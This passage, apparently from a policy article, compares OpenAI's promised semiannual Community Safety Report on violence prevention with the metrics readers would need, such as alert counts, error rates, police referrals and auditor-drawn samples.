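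OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. Rijo reports that it will address violence prevention, "other community safety issues" and the effectiveness of the safeguards, but that OpenAI has not said which measures it will publish. The table compares the promise with what readers would need.

| What a report should contain | What OpenAI has promised |
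|---|---|
| Alerts, reviews, unread cases and each type of intervention, counted by person as well as by case | "Relevant data", with no list |
| Precision after review and estimated sensitivity, with the sampling method and margins of error | Findings on the effectiveness of safeguards, with no measure named |
| Waiting times, including the slowest tenth of cases and nights | Nothing specific |
| Results of planted cases and reviewers' override rates | Nothing specific |
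| Appeals, reversals and checks of decisions that nobody appealed | Nothing specific |
| Referrals by country, and what the recipients did | Nothing specific |
| What happened to users, and how many the company could not reach | Nothing specific |
| Changes to definitions, detectors and thresholds during the period | New safeguards and policy changes |
| Examples, including cases the company got wrong | Anonymised examples of violence-related harm and lessons learned |

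The promised account of how OpenAI trains its systems to detect and respond to violence would be useful background, but it can't replace results. Examples help readers understand ambiguous cases, but a company that chooses its own examples will be tempted to choose successes. An outside auditor could pick some of the examples at random.

The first edition will probably contain little about the automatic ending of chats, because OpenAI planned to introduce it only in the last weeks of the period. It could cover alerts to parents in much more detail, because they ran throughout the period. Publishing the number of linked accounts, the share of alerts sent within an hour and an estimate of missed cases would answer Torney and Radesky and resolve most of the dispute with Common Sense Media. There were more than 200 police referrals between July and September, and the edition could also report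 how many of them the police found useful.

OpenAI has good reasons to withhold some details. Exact thresholds would help dangerous users avoid detection, and a small number of referrals in a small country might identify someone. OpenAI could give those details to an auditor and publish the rest as rates or ranges. The auditor should also draw the samples for estimating misses, since a company can inflate its measured sensitivity by choosing where to look.

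Readers will also need consistent definitions across editions. If OpenAI changes what counts as a violent threat between the first and second reports, it should publish the new figures under both definitions for at least one period. Otherwise readers couldn't tell whether missed cases fell because oversight improved or because the definition narrowed.
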